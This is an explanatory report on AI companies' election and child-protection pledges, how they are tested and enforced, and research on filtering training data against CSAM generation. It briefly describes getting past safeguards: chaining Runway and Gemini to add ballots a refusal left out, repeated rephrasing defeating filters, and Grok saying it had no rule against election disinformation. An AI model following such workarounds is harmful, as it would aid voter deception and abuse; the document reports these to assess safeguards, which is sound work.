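# AI companies' published commitments on elections and child protection: what they contain and how they are checked

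## What these commitments are and how they can be checked

Companies that develop generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, publish promises to limit the harm people can do with it. An election commitment is a promise about the use of a company's AI to mislead voters, disrupt voting or run deceptive political campaigns, or about the voting information the AI gives. A child-protection commitment is a promise about sexual material depicting minors, the exploitation of minors, or minors who use the company's products. Companies make some of these promises alone and others jointly. Most of the promises are voluntary, although some of the conduct they address, such as making or sharing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is a crime.

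In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made early joint voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more followed that September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test products before release, share information about risks, and label AI-generated content with watermarks or other technology. Such labels are a form of provenance data, which is a watermark or attached record showing that AI made or altered a file. More specific pledges came in 2024. Companies announced the Munich accord on deceptive AI in elections in February, and AI companies began to adopt the Safety by Design principles on child sexual abuse in April.

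### From final testing to public use

AI companies publish their commitments in several kinds of document, which are easiest to tell apart by following one model to its release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own process on a web page called the Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026. The page is a self-report that nobody outside the company has confirmed. It covers only Anthropic's practice, though other large developers publish the same kinds of document.

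Two of the documents, the joint pledge and the usage policy, are usually in place before the model is. In a joint pledge, several companies state their aims in general terms. A usage policy sets out a company's rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits child exploitation content, as well as disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections. Such election rules have to cover anything from one person's false notice about polling hours to an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or an election through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification.

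As the release approaches, testers look for weaknesses by trying to make the model break the rules, a practice called red teaming. In Anthropic's version, called policy vulnerability testing, staff and outside specialists work through topics from the usage policy; for elections they look at misinformation, bias and adversarial abuse. The results go to the people who fine-tune the model (adjust it with further training) and to those who build the safeguards around it. In one case, specialists at Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, described signals that often appear when an adult grooms a child. Anthropic used their advice to revise its usage policy, fine-tune its models, design tests for later ones and update its classifiers. Classifiers are automated systems that sort inputs or outputs into categories, and these ones flag likely violations. Access then widens in steps,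 typically from employees to selected customers to everyone.

When a company releases a new model, it also publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family and includes information on child-safety testing. System cards often report an appropriate-response rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model declines harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones. Helping matters as well as declining, because a model that refused every question about voting would never misinform a voter but also couldn't help anyone learn how to register. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal.

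After a model is released to the public, classifiers and human reviewers look for violations, and the company can warn, restrict or ban users. Companies report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. They publish counts of these actions on periodically updated transparency pages.

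The last type of document is the progress report, in which a company describes what it has done under a joint pledge. Anthropic's hub serves this purpose and also describes the company's general practices. Most entries end with the names of the pledges they relate to. The company keeps archived versions for each half-year since January 2025, so readers can see when the wording of a promise changed.

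### Why elections and children have pledges of their own

Large AI developers also publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, but their commitments on elections and children are mostly elsewhere. Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which require the company to add stronger security and safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. The thresholds currently concern the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI itself. The company uses the second, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, a California law on developers of the most capable models. The framework covers cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation".

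A different part of the hub lists election integrity and image-based sexual abuse, alongside terrorist and extremist content, as areas with "their own dedicated sets of commitments". The election entry refers to the Munich accord, and the child-safety entry refers to Safety by Design and to separate White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The division is not exact, since harmful manipulation could include manipulating voters.

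The split probably exists because thresholds suit dangers that arrive with a new capability. A developer can try to find out before release whether a model can give a novice serious help with a pathogen. Election deception has no comparable moment, because quite weak models can already write a convincing message that the polls close two hours early. The harm depends more on how many people try it, how far the messages spread and how quickly someone notices. Sexual material depicting a child is likewise abusive even if a simple model made it. Promises in these two areas therefore deal mostly with rules, filters, reporting and cooperation.

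A more recent White House pledge concerns catastrophic risks. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The point-by-point account in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, but not risks to elections or minors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, but on the reported terms those auditors have no duty to examine an election or child-protection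 commitment.

### Promises to do, to achieve and to tell

What counts as keeping a promise depends on the kind of promise. A company may promise to do something, such as run tests; to achieve an outcome, such as a model that refuses certain requests; or to tell the public something, such as the test results.

The first kind of commitment is a promise to do something. For example, Anthropic writes that it commissions outside specialists to test for violations of its usage policy. To check this, someone outside the company would have to confirm that the tests took place, when, and on which version of the model. The specialists or an auditor with access to the records could do that. Their confirmation would show that the company made an effort, but the tests may still have been easy, or the company may have ignored the results.

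The wording of some of Anthropic's commitments leaves little for an outsider to hold the company to. Anthropic lists child-safety techniques that it "may employ", so failing to use one would hardly break the commitment. It applies filters for CSAM to "some of our datasets", and a reviewer would need to know which ones before testing that statement. The election banner appears "when appropriate in select countries". There may be good practical reasons for each of these phrases.

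Checking a promise to achieve a result requires testing whether the model achieves it. Testers decide what counts as a failure, then send the model a large number of prompts, some harmful and some legitimate, and count the appropriate responses. Even if a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/300, or 1 percent. At that rate, a million such requests would yield 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users send, but a determined user will rephrase a request many times until one version works. Testing can disprove a promise that a model will never do something, since one clear failure is enough, but it cannot prove that the promise will hold.

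Promises to publish information are the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether the system card appeared with the model and whether it contains the child-safety results the company said it would publish. But a document can be on time and complete and still be wrong, so readers need a source other than the company to check its accuracy.

A single safeguard can involve all three. Anthropic scans uploads with hash matching, in which software computes a file's digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. New material isn't on the list, so the company uses classifiers to detect it, including new AI-generated CSAM, which is CSAM made or altered with AI. An auditor could establish whether the scanners are running. If the company publishes the number of reports it has sent to NCMEC, NCMEC can compare that number with its own records. The share of abusive uploads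 that the scanners catch would best show whether the safeguard works, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows how many got through.

### The model and the product

A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. A product is the app or website people use, which combines a model with many other components. Several products can share one model. For example, Claude is available through Anthropic's own app, Claude.ai, through an interface (an API) that other companies' software can call, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

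If a model has learned in training to refuse a request, it has that tendency in every product that uses it. Other safeguards are specific to one product. On Claude.ai, an election banner directs American users to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic also uses the Claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, to tell Claude when its training data ends. That date matters for elections because Anthropic does not train its models often enough for them to know current election news without searching the web. The company runs hash matching on all its first-party services, but it runs its classifiers for new CSAM on Claude.ai. Partners that offer Claude through their own services maintain their own screening.

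Readers can easily mistake a promise about a product for a promise about a model, as Anthropic's age limit shows. Users of Claude.ai must be at least 18. When Anthropic detects signs that an account holder may be younger, it disables the account and offers an age check through an outside firm, Yoti. But it also lets other organisations use its API to build tools for minors, such as educational ones, if they follow additional guidelines. A twelve-year-old may therefore use Claude legitimately through another organisation's product, where the child's protection depends partly on how well that organisation follows the guidelines.

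Tests can go wrong in the same way. A researcher who sends voting questions through the API will see no banner and perhaps no web search, so the answers may be worse than those a voter would get on Claude.ai. A refusal on Claude.ai may come from the model or from a classifier that blocked the exchange, and another product with the same model may lack that classifier. Researchers therefore need to report the model, the product, its settings and the date with each test result. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, users can run it without the developer's filters and can retrain it to weaken its refusals.

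How hard a promise is to keep also depends on what the company's model can produce. Claude does not generate images or video of people, so Anthropic can truthfully state that Claude cannot produce image-based CSAM. Anthropic still has to deal with uploads of such material, text that sexualises minors, and requests for code that would help an abuser. The same joint pledge is much harder to keep for a company that makes an image generator.

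### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether companies keep their election and child-protection commitments comes in five main kinds:

- Companies' own tests before release, which they report mainly in system cards, measure how a model responds to prompts that the company has chosen.
- Enforcement figures are a company's counts of what it caught and did after release, such as accounts banned, influence operations disrupted and reports sent to NCMEC.
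- In outside reviews of progress reports, researchers compare what a company has reported with what it promised.
- In outside tests of released products, journalists, academics or advocacy groups put prompts to a product that the public can use and record what comes back.
- Incidents, leaked documents and official investigations bring to light particular failures, and sometimes internal rules, that a company did not choose to publish.

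## What companies promise about elections

Most large AI developers share one election commitment, the Munich accord, and add their own rules. Technology companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024, and its full text is in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Twenty-seven companies eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The conference coordinates the signatories, and its list of them includes the social network X but not xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot.

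### What the Munich accord covers

The signatories define deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

That definition does not cover text. It includes a cloned voice giving the wrong closing time for the polls, but not a chatbot-written text message with the same false information sent to ten thousand phones. It also leaves out a chatbot's unintentional error about a registration deadline.

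The accord applies to large platforms open to the public and to open foundation models, which are general-purpose models that anyone can download and adapt. It exempts research demos and models meant mainly for business customers. It also excludes crude edits made without AI, although the signatories acknowledge that these "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes.

Because of these limits, most of the accord does not apply to Anthropic's Claude. Claude does not make pictures or video of people, though it can read text aloud in a synthetic voice. For a company like Anthropic, its own usage policy matters far more than the accord.

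In pursuit of seven general goals, the signatories committed to eight steps "through 2024":

| Commitment | What the signatories promised | Room left by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Support ways to identify AI-generated images and certify where content came from; work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic output | The work "could include" watermarks or signed metadata; labels only "as appropriate" |
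| 2. Assessment | Assess the models covered by the accord for the risk of deceptive election content | No method, date or duty to publish the results |
| 3. Detection | Seek to detect such content on their own platforms | "This might include" any of several measures |
| 4. Response | Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect | No duty to remove it or label it |
| 5. Cooperation | Share best practices across the industry | Only "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals |
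| 6. Transparency | Tell the public how they deal with such content | "For instance" by publishing policies; no schedule or format |
| 7. Engagement | Keep talking to civil society groups and academics | "Continuing", so existing contacts may be enough |
| 8. Public awareness | Support efforts to educate the public | Campaigns, tools, or "otherwise supporting" other people's work |

The list opens with a firm phrase, "we commit to the following steps", but most of the wording that follows is not firm. Under the third commitment, a platform might run detection software, read the provenance data that other companies attach, use content moderators, let uploaders declare that they used AI, or give the public a way to report suspected fakes. Because "and/or" connects these options, a company that only added a report button could argue that it had kept its word.

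None of the eight commitments requires a developer to make its model refuse any request. Prevention is one of the goals, but it is described as "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", so a company could meet it through research alone. The second commitment comes closest to requiring refusals, because it asks companies to assess their models in order to improve their controls. Otherwise, the signatories promised efforts and information, but no particular result.

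Part of the reason is probably that the signatories are so varied. Besides model developers, they include the chip designer Arm, the security firm McAfee, the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, and TikTok. No single set of precise duties could fit all of them. The companies could still have written one set for developers and another for platforms, but they did no more than limit the third and fourth commitments to platforms.

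### What became of the accord after 2024

The accord's eight steps expired at the end of 2024, and the Munich Security Conference's page on the accord records no renewal. The page lists a discussion among signatories and officials in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in February 2025, where 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society talked about the accord and the future of AI and elections. The seven goals have no end date, so the accord arguably still stands as a statement of principle.

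Anthropic still listed the "Munich Accord on Elections" among its related commitments in July 2026. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has been the most persistent in citing the accord. In May 2024, he asked for specifics on what companies were doing to fulfill it, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024). In another letter, he described his requests to AI and media-editing companies as a follow-up to those questions.

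That later letter went out in March 2026. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the letter's requests for transparency, collaboration and means of enforcement. *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, in Biometric Update, interprets the letter to mean that voluntary promises were no longer enough.

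State law now goes further than part of the first commitment. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to supply provenance data with the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). In 2024 the companies had promised only to work toward such labels where appropriate. Ahmed also found that Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but no longer did so in October. That change would probably not have broken the accord, even if it had still been in force, because the signatories never promised a label that voters could see, as opposed to one that software can read.

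### What companies let political users do

Anthropic's rules cover more than the accord does. According to the summary in *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026), customers may not use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, make fake digital content that influences political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems, or spread misleading information about how to vote. The summary has no exception for text and no expiry date, so the false text message about polling hours, which the accord does not cover, breaks Anthropic's rules.

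Anthropic says Claude "can't be used" for these purposes, meaning that customers aren't allowed to use it for them. For its own part, the company promises to look for violations, using automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse, and to test how the model responds. The near-perfect scores on some of those tests measure the model's behaviour, not whether customers follow the rule.

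Anthropic also promises to be even-handed, a commitment that is not in the accord. It applies to ordinary answers to voters, where no one is trying to deceive them. The company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and adds instructions on neutrality to the system prompt on Claude.ai. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly on Anthropic's test.

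Companies differ most visibly on legitimate campaigning. Anthropic counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with. OpenAI's written rules are stricter. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that ChatGPT's rules bar campaigns from using it to make advertisements, and that campaigns were doing so anyway. The Post found 39 congressional candidates whose financial disclosures listed an OpenAI subscription. A subscription alone is weak evidence that a campaign broke the rules, since the campaign might use ChatGPT to tidy up a spreadsheet. But the ban is hard to enforce because forbidden text can look just like permitted text. For example, a paragraph praising a candidate's record on schools could come from a campaign office, a supporter or a student.

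Pictures of real candidates raise a different problem, because a convincing fake can do harm whoever requests it. Anthropic largely avoids this problem, but it is central for companies with image generators, and OpenAI has made promises about it for years. In a November 2024 update to its election plan, OpenAI (2024) listed deepfake prevention among the safeguards it had put in place before that year's US vote. Two outside tests from October 2026 cast doubt on how well such safeguards work across the industry. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced false images about midterm candidates 80 percent of the time.

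xAI is the company whose position is least clear. Ahmed, who tested chatbots for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reports that Grok told the testers: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." This is weak evidence about xAI's policy. Chatbots often describe their developers' rules wrongly. Grok may have drawn the answer from instructions that xAI gives the model, from a public document in its training data, or from nothing in particular. Only xAI's written terms can settle what its customers may do. Even if the words "election disinformation" are absent from those terms, a general ban on fraud or impersonation could still cover much of the same conduct. What the reply does reveal is that the model, when asked, treated election disinformation as something it had no rule against, and that is a reasonable thing to worry about whatever the terms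 contain.

### Sending voters to official sources

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to help Americans find reliable voting information before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Both use the same supplier, Democracy Works, but in different ways.

In 2024, Anthropic introduced a banner on Claude.ai that appears when a user asks about voter registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot. It links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter guide run by Democracy Works, where the user can find the answer. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections later in 2026 and intended to look at other countries after that.

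The banner covers only some of the questions voters ask. To tell someone who is running in their district, for example, Claude has to search the web for recent news. Before the midterms, Anthropic tested whether Claude searched when it should, using more than 200 questions, each worded three ways. Such a test can show that Claude looked something up, but not whether it found a good page and reported it correctly. Anthropic advises users to verify anything important with official sources.

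According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, ChatGPT can now provide registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works within the chat, in several languages. Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. Its chief executive, Luis Lozada, said in the organisation's announcement that the partnership was to make accurate information "available on demand for millions of Americans". In 2024 OpenAI had worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states.

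An answer inside the chat is more convenient than a link, and more people will probably read it. But the model restates the official data in its own words and can garble it, a risk that a link avoids. Because both companies rely on the same supplier, Democracy Works, a mistake there could also reach users of both products on the same day. That risk seems acceptable, since the alternative is to rely on a model's memory of election law that may have changed since the model was trained.

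OpenAI's other, broader plans for the midterms included support for cybersecurity defenders and more openness about which content is AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI prepares ChatGPT for the election misinformation wave*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* traced the plan to the industry's 2024 commitments, which some critics had thought inadequate. In the last days of the campaign, OpenAI also ran an election operations center, which Parks (2026) called a "war room" in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*.

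### What lawmakers asked for in 2026

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 asking companies for more than this. On 13 May, two House members, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, wrote to the heads of seven AI companies. MeriTalk reported that the companies had 30 days to explain how they would keep biased, inaccurate or misleading election information from voters. *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026), from Lawler's office, warns that if one side floods the internet with its version of events, a chatbot may absorb that version and present it "with authority". The Munich signatories did not address this risk. The two members argued that as chatbots replace search engines, chatbot makers' duties come to resemble those of a broadcaster or publisher more than those of a software company.

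In June a group of civil society organisations also issued an appeal, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They pointed out that changes in election law and widespread redistricting had left many people unsure where and how to vote, so false information could do more damage than usual.

In August, Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, and 18 colleagues wrote to Meta, whose promises cover a huge distribution network as well as a chatbot. Jackson (2026), in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, describes their concerns about cuts to fact-checking and the spread of AI-generated content. The questions Mullin's office published were unusually concrete. One was how much content Meta had removed for breaking its rules since January 2025, compared with 2024 and 2023. Meta can answer that with a number, which a later Congress can compare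 with newer figures.

Two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and elections wrote to social media companies and AI developers. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 October that they wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle sent the letter, which urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work in the final days, as quoted by Targeted News Service.

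Warner, who was up for re-election, spoke to Virginia reporters the next day about what was apparently the same letter. He called it "fairly testy" and said it had gone to 25 of the largest technology companies. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, reports that he accused the companies of having "hugely failed" to keep their pledge to remove election deepfakes, or at least to mark them plainly as AI-made.

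If Warner meant the Munich accord, he described a stronger promise than the companies made. They promised to seek to detect fakes on their platforms and to address them appropriately, until the end of 2024. They did not promise to remove or label every fake, and by October 2026 none of the eight steps still bound them. It is fair to criticise companies for doing less than they did two years earlier, which is what "backsliding" means. It is harder to show that they broke their word, largely because the accord was worded so loosely.

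Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, so the lawmakers who wrote the letters will gain the power to subpoena when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate, and its categories include platforms and elections. A subpoena could produce internal records that no company has promised to publish.

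### How wide election rules should be

These letters stem from a disagreement about how cautious an AI product should be with requests related to elections. Ahmed wants companies to be especially cautious about elections, as they already are about certain other sensitive topics, and thinks an outright refusal may sometimes be the best answer. One reason is that partial refusals are easy to undo. When his team asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The team then gave the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots.

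The other side raises an old objection about censorship. *Democrat Senators Demand Big Tech Censor Americans Ahead Of Election* (2024), published by the partisan conservative outlet The Federalist, attacked an earlier letter in which Democratic senators asked 11 social media and messaging companies to put more resources into fighting election disinformation. It complained that politicians with a stake in the result were pressing companies to suppress what those politicians regarded as false. The article was about the removal of posts, but the same complaint applies to chatbots.

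A chatbot designed to be cautious about elections may end up refusing political requests in general. If it declines anything involving a named candidate, it will stop some fakes, but it will also turn away a cartoonist who wants to mock a senator and a volunteer who needs a leaflet for a school board race. The Munich accord partly addresses this problem. In some of its firmest language, it says platforms "will pay attention to context" and safeguard satirical, artistic and political expression. But that commitment covers how platforms treat content people have already posted, so it doesn't protect someone whose request a model refuses.

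Anthropic's tests check for over-refusal more directly, because half of the prompts in its main election test are legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil. The company is also working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle freedom of expression. One is The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

The two camps may disagree more in principle than they need to in practice. A strict rule against telling voters the wrong polling date would restrict little legitimate speech, because no satire or campaign speech depends on doing so and official records settle the correct date. The censorship objection is strongest for disputed claims about a candidate's record. For images, much depends on how realistic they look. Ahmed reports that by October 2026, ChatGPT was answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Cartoons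 still leave room for satire and are mostly useless for forgery, though this approach would prevent satire that relies on looking like a photograph.

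## What companies promise about children

Promises about "child safety" address two different problems. In the first, someone uses AI against a child, for example to turn a school photograph into a sexual image or to write grooming messages. The child may never have used an AI product. In the second, the child is the user and the danger comes from the conversation itself, for example when a chatbot plays the romantic partner of a 14-year-old or responds badly to a teenager who mentions self-harm. Each problem needs its own safeguards, such as filters for abusive images in the first case and age checks in the second.

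The two problems overlap in schools, where children have used AI to make sexual images of classmates. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reports having been the victim of a fake nude.

Eleven companies have committed to the Safety by Design principles, a fairly detailed shared pledge on the first problem. Companies mostly write their own rules on the second.

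### The Safety by Design principles

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people who work on responsible technology, announced the principles on 23 April 2024 (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). The principles, one for each stage of a model's life, have three sub-principles each. The duties below come from the full wording, which Thorn (2024) published.

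| Stage | Sub-principle | A concrete duty |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly | Detect and remove CSAM from training data, and report confirmed cases to the authorities |
| Develop | Stress-test models | Test throughout development whether a model can produce abusive material, "within the bounds of law" |
| Develop | Provide provenance data that survives misuse | Develop ways to recognise images and videos that the company's tools have made |
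| Deploy | Safeguard products | Combat abusive content throughout the system, and let users report it |
| Deploy | Host models responsibly | Assess the company's own models before hosting them, and have clear rules against outside models that generate abuse |
| Deploy | Encourage developers to take ownership | "Endeavor" to publish a child-safety section with information about each model |
| Maintain | Avoid spreading harmful tools | Remove "nudify" services and models built for abuse from platforms and search results |
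| Maintain | Invest in research | Study how people misuse the company's products, and keep safeguards up to date |
| Maintain | Fight abuse on platforms | Detect and remove CSAM, whether or not AI made it |

This pledge is firmer than the Munich accord. Platforms that signed the accord promised to "seek to" detect deceptive content, while these companies promised to detect and remove CSAM. These companies also agreed to publish their progress, and the principles have no end date.

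The pledge also covers text, which the accord does not. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the white paper behind the principles, uses the term child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) alongside CSAM. CSEM includes grooming messages, sexual extortion messages, advertisements and requests for CSAM, and writing that promotes sexual interest in children. The pledge therefore covers a chatbot that drafts a grooming message, even if it never makes a picture.

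The wording on provenance is softer. Companies need only be "considering incorporating watermarking" or similar techniques, and only where technically feasible. Stress-testing is limited because it is illegal in the United States to generate CSAM deliberately, even as a test. The white paper suggests that testers instead check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic children. If it does both readily and is good at combining concepts, they should suspect that it can produce abusive images too.

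A company could sign up to the principles alone or also to the white paper's more detailed measures. Descriptions of the commitment also vary. Thorn wrote that every signatory had "committed to" the principles, but Mistral AI, a French developer, says "We will work towards implementing the following". Under that wording, Mistral could leave a duty unmet for years and still say it was working on it.

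Some of these pledges are becoming formal standards. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) says the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data. Thorn has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a safety protocol that extends the original principles. Thorn presents such technical standards as a way to make outside audits possible.

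### Who signed and who did not

Ten companies signed at the launch. Six were large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon), and the other four were Stability AI, Mistral AI, Civitai and Metaphysic. Civitai runs a site where people share image-generating models, and Metaphysic makes visual effects for film studios. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July. The outsourcing firm Teleperformance promised to help its clients meet the principles. The same eleven companies, the original ten and Invoke, appear in Thorn's October 2025 annual progress report.

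xAI is not among them. Nor is Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, or any Chinese developer. xAI's absence matters more since early 2026, when its Grok chatbot drew official investigations over sexualised images.

Hugging Face, which hosts an enormous number of other people's models, and the chatbot developer Inflection are two odder absences from the list of signatories, because both helped write the white paper. Hugging Face is the more important of the two because it could stop people from downloading an abusive model. Kale and colleagues say that model-hosting platforms generally prohibit models that can produce CSAM, but that enforcement varies.

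A company that hasn't signed may still have good safeguards, and the criminal law on CSAM applies to it anyway. But the public has no list of duties the company has accepted and no promise from it to report on them.

### Why removing abusive images is not enough

An image generator may be able to produce abusive pictures of children even if its training data contained none. These models learn features separately and can combine them in new ways, which is why one can draw an astronaut riding a horse. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine those as well. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, or concept fusion.

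Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with harmless features. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, people in glasses, with no overlap between the two sets. The models could then produce blond people in glasses, and did so reliably once there was enough training data.

The white paper recommends keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 percent, and at that rate it would miss six million in a dataset with 100 million pictures of children.

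The team then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and tried to make each model produce a picture of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for an abusive image. Human raters judged the results. Even with the models trained on filtered data, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get the stand-in picture with high probability.

It is hard to make a filter strong enough because people can keep trying. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a filter cuts the success rate to one prompt in five, somebody who tries 12 times still has about a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

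Filtering did make some difference. Children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. As a side effect, the filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to show a young woman when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in, because putting them on a child's face may be easier or harder than producing the combination that matters. The team also used an older model design than the ones behind today's leading products. The figure of 12 prompts is therefore not a measurement of any current product. But both teams found that models can combine what their developers kept apart, and the law prevents almost everyone from running the direct test.

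The Safety by Design signatories promised to address the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same image, video or audio data. However, the white paper's specific measure, "best efforts" to separate the two, applies only to open-source models. Developers of closed models can address the risk in other ways, such as blocking prompts and checking outputs. After the first year, Thorn concluded that more companies needed a strategy for this problem. It also warned that ordinary pornography filters can miss signs specific to CSAM, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where the material came from.

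### The White House commitments of 2024

In a second joint pledge, companies address the combination problem by promising to remove nudity instead. The White House (2024) announced the pledge on 12 September 2024 among a set of voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both CSAM and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent.

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to source their training data responsibly and protect it from abusive images, to stress-test their models, and to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages many developers use for training, made only the first of these commitments. Google and Meta made none of them, although the announcement described their work against abusive images in search results and on social media.

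The first two commitments closely follow the wording of Safety by Design, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed. The only new commitment for those companies was to remove nude images "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". An exception is sensible because a model for dermatologists needs pictures of skin, but each company decides for itself when removal is appropriate. The announcement set no deadline and required no progress report.

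Removing images of nudity from training data is no more certain to work than removing images of children. Creţu and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator whose developers left out training images that scored high on an automatic test for sexual content. Other researchers later showed that it could still produce sexually explicit images. Creţu and colleagues chose to test a filter for children partly because sexual content is harder to define than childhood.

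### How the product changes the cost of a promise

Some signatories meet several duties because of what they sell. *Safety by Design*, which Portnoff and Simpson (2025) wrote for Thorn, collects the companies' own accounts. Civitai and Invoke said they developed no models of their own, so they had no training data to clean. Anthropic said that in the first year it had no model that produced images, video or audio, so it had nothing to watermark. Metaphysic worked with material supplied by film studios and gave nobody outside the company direct access to its models.

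OpenAI has many more duties because it offers text, images, audio and video, both to consumers and to other businesses. For example, it told Thorn that it uses a classifier to predict whether an uploaded picture shows a minor, and limits how such pictures can be edited. Civitai's difficulty is that it hosts models uploaded by the public, and would have to find out what each one can do. Simply counting fulfilled duties would therefore favour companies with narrow products, regardless of their effort.

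A signatory can also rely on a company outside the pledge to carry out a duty. Mistral offered image generation that it bought from Black Forest Labs, a German developer that has not signed the pledge, and relied on that company's provenance tools. Mistral remains responsible for what it offers its users, but Black Forest Labs has not promised Thorn anything about how it trains or tests the model.

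The largest difference is between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. If someone finds a way to get abusive images from a closed model, its developer can block the method the same day and ban the account. A developer that has released the weights cannot take back the copies or see what people do with them.

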